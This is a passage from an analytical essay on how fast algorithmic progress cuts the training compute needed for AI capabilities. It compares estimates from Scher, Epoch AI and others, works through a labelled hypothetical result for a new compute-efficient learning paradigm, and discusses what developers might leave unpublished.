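1. Choose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
2. Find the models that reached this score with less training compute than any model before them.
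3. Fit a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Its slope gives the yearly fall.
4. Repeat this for other scores and combine the slopes.

The median slope is a 16-fold fall per year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose himself, is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The average depends heavily on one score, 45 points, where six models released within seven months imply a fall of almost 30,000-fold a year. Leaving out that score reduces the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but barely changes the median. Scher's overall forecast for the coming year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

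Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind first objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, were driving the result. Scher left them out and got 44 and 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. His other objections are harder to answer. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks, and test questions may leak into their training data. Reasoning models also move some compute from training to inference, and Scher's method doesn't count inference compute. Shah still agreed that threefold is too low, and forecast that the compute needed to reach one capability level would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

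Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates in a 2026 newsletter and found error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Lines like Scher's each rest on a handful of models. The alternative, a statistical model relating compute, capability and release date, uses more of the data but depends on its assumptions. One such model assumed that every lab's software was equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. The newsletter's author, who helped build that model, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate includes post-training (the refinement that follows pretraining), which the older estimates mostly leave out.

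The estimates also measure different things. Scher's is a catch-up rate, or how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has it. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve because of better algorithms. Catch-up may be faster because followers can train on the leader's output and know that the goal is reachable. A new learner that meets the fourth criterion can't use a leader's output, so comparing it with Scher's rates is a strict test.

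At a yearly gain of $r$, ordinary progress takes $\ln 10/\ln r$ years to deliver a tenfold saving in compute and three times as long to deliver a thousandfold saving:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold saving | Time for a thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, compute halves every 8 months | 2.8 | 27 months | 6.6 years |
| Amodei | 4 | 20 months | 5.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | 10 | 12 months | 3.0 years |
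| Scher, median | 16 | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 57 | 7 months | 1.7 years |

A one-time tenfold gain is therefore worth between seven months and a little over two years of ordinary progress. It would be valuable but wouldn't indicate a new paradigm, because transformers have already produced gains of about that size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's earlier Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips.

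A thousandfold gain in one step over the best standard recipe of the same month would stand out at any of these rates, but the same gain over a model from several years earlier could be ordinary. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, matching a 2022 model's abilities would take 1,000 times less compute by 2025. Byrnes's prediction of 1,000 times less training compute than in 2022 is remarkable only because he expects that to be enough for human-level ability.

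These rates are for compute, and none of the estimates tracks data efficiency in the same way. The rates also may not continue. Many past gains depended on scale, which Forethought considers weak evidence against projecting the rates forward.

### A result that would meet all six

Suppose a university group releases a learning program that starts from random weights. The group trains it on text written before 2022, so that language models wrote almost none of it. Another team tunes a standard transformer just as carefully and measures how much data and computation the transformer needs to reach the same validation loss. The numbers in this example are invented.

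| Tokens, new learner | Tokens, standard model | Data-efficiency multiplier | FLOP, new learner | FLOP, standard model | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 billion | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10 times |
| 1 billion | 50 billion | 50 | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 7.5 × 10²⁰ | 100 times |
| 10 billion | 2.5 trillion | 250 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 times |

(The standard models have one parameter for every 20 tokens, as the Chinchilla rule recommends.)

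The first row alone would look like a good Slowrun entry that also saved computation. The trend matters much more because both advantages grow with scale, and the last row is worth at least 1.7 years of ordinary progress even on the fastest estimate above.

The same program, with the same settings, then has to learn from other kinds of data. Trained only on BabyView's 868 hours of video, it correctly names 75% of ImageNet's objects, while DINOv2 scored about 53% on the same test with more video. It also finishes most of 50 new games, which an outside group designed after the program was final, in no more moves than the median person who succeeded. It uses less than 10¹⁸ FLOP per game, which is close to what a brain performs in ten minutes on Carlsmith's central estimate.

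Several controls would make the result hard to explain away:

- The testers replace every token with another one chosen at random, consistently throughout the text, and retrain both systems. A learner that really starts from nothing does equally well, because the patterns are unchanged. One with a hidden pretrained part does worse.
- The group removes each built-in assumption in turn, such as the idea that neighbouring pixels belong together, and publishes the scores.
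- The total computation includes failed runs and any automated search that helped to design the program.
- Two outside groups train it again, one with the released code and the other with its own version written from the published description. Both use hidden tests of grammar, knowledge and reasoning.

Most of the checking would be cheap. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1* put the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's worth, at $200,000. At that price, the new learner's largest run would cost about $1,300. The standard model it has to beat would cost about $1.3 million, but existing open models with known amounts of training data could serve as a rough substitute.

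Such a result would be strong evidence of a more compute-efficient paradigm, though it wouldn't show that the system could do a job or run a company. It might also come late, because a single program that did well at text, video and unfamiliar games could already be past the point from which Byrnes counts his two years. If reproducing the result took six months, that would be a quarter of the two years, or all of the time in his fastest case.

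The results in the first two rows would be available much sooner, and at the same price the new learner's runs would cost about $5 in total. A saving in both data and computation that grew this quickly would justify starting replication at once, even though a text-only result at two scales leaves most of the criteria unmet. Waiting for all six criteria would reduce false alarms but leave less time to act.

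### What a developer could leave unpublished

Nearly all of these signals depend on what the developer discloses. If it sells access to a model, outsiders can measure the model's scores, speed and price, but the developer can still withhold how much data and how many FLOP it used for training, whether it used teacher models, and how the advantage changed with scale. From outside, a new kind of learner with high scores might look like another large language model. A very low price would be a clue, but the developer could charge the market rate and keep the difference.

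In Byrnes's scenario there might be nothing to measure, because he thinks the new systems probably won't be deployed at all and that superintelligence may arrive while their developers are still testing. Chip purchases wouldn't reveal much either if training took as little computing power as he expects. He estimates that once the method was known, tens of thousands of organisations and people around the world could train such a system from scratch.

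Cautious developers would have especially good reasons not to publish their results. Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would work only if one group was far ahead, kept its algorithms secret and spent its lead on safety testing. Even then he expects it to gain months rather than years. Competitors would learn from a record score on a public benchmark that the method works, so the group would have to keep its score private. Once a method works well, a lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

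The early stage is likely to be more open. Byrnes believes that progress towards the new paradigm currently depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code. He expects their methods to attract little attention or money until they can do something language models can't. Before then, a small contest with a fixed amount of data is one of the few places where such a method could be compared fairly with a transformer, and the researchers would still have a reason to enter.
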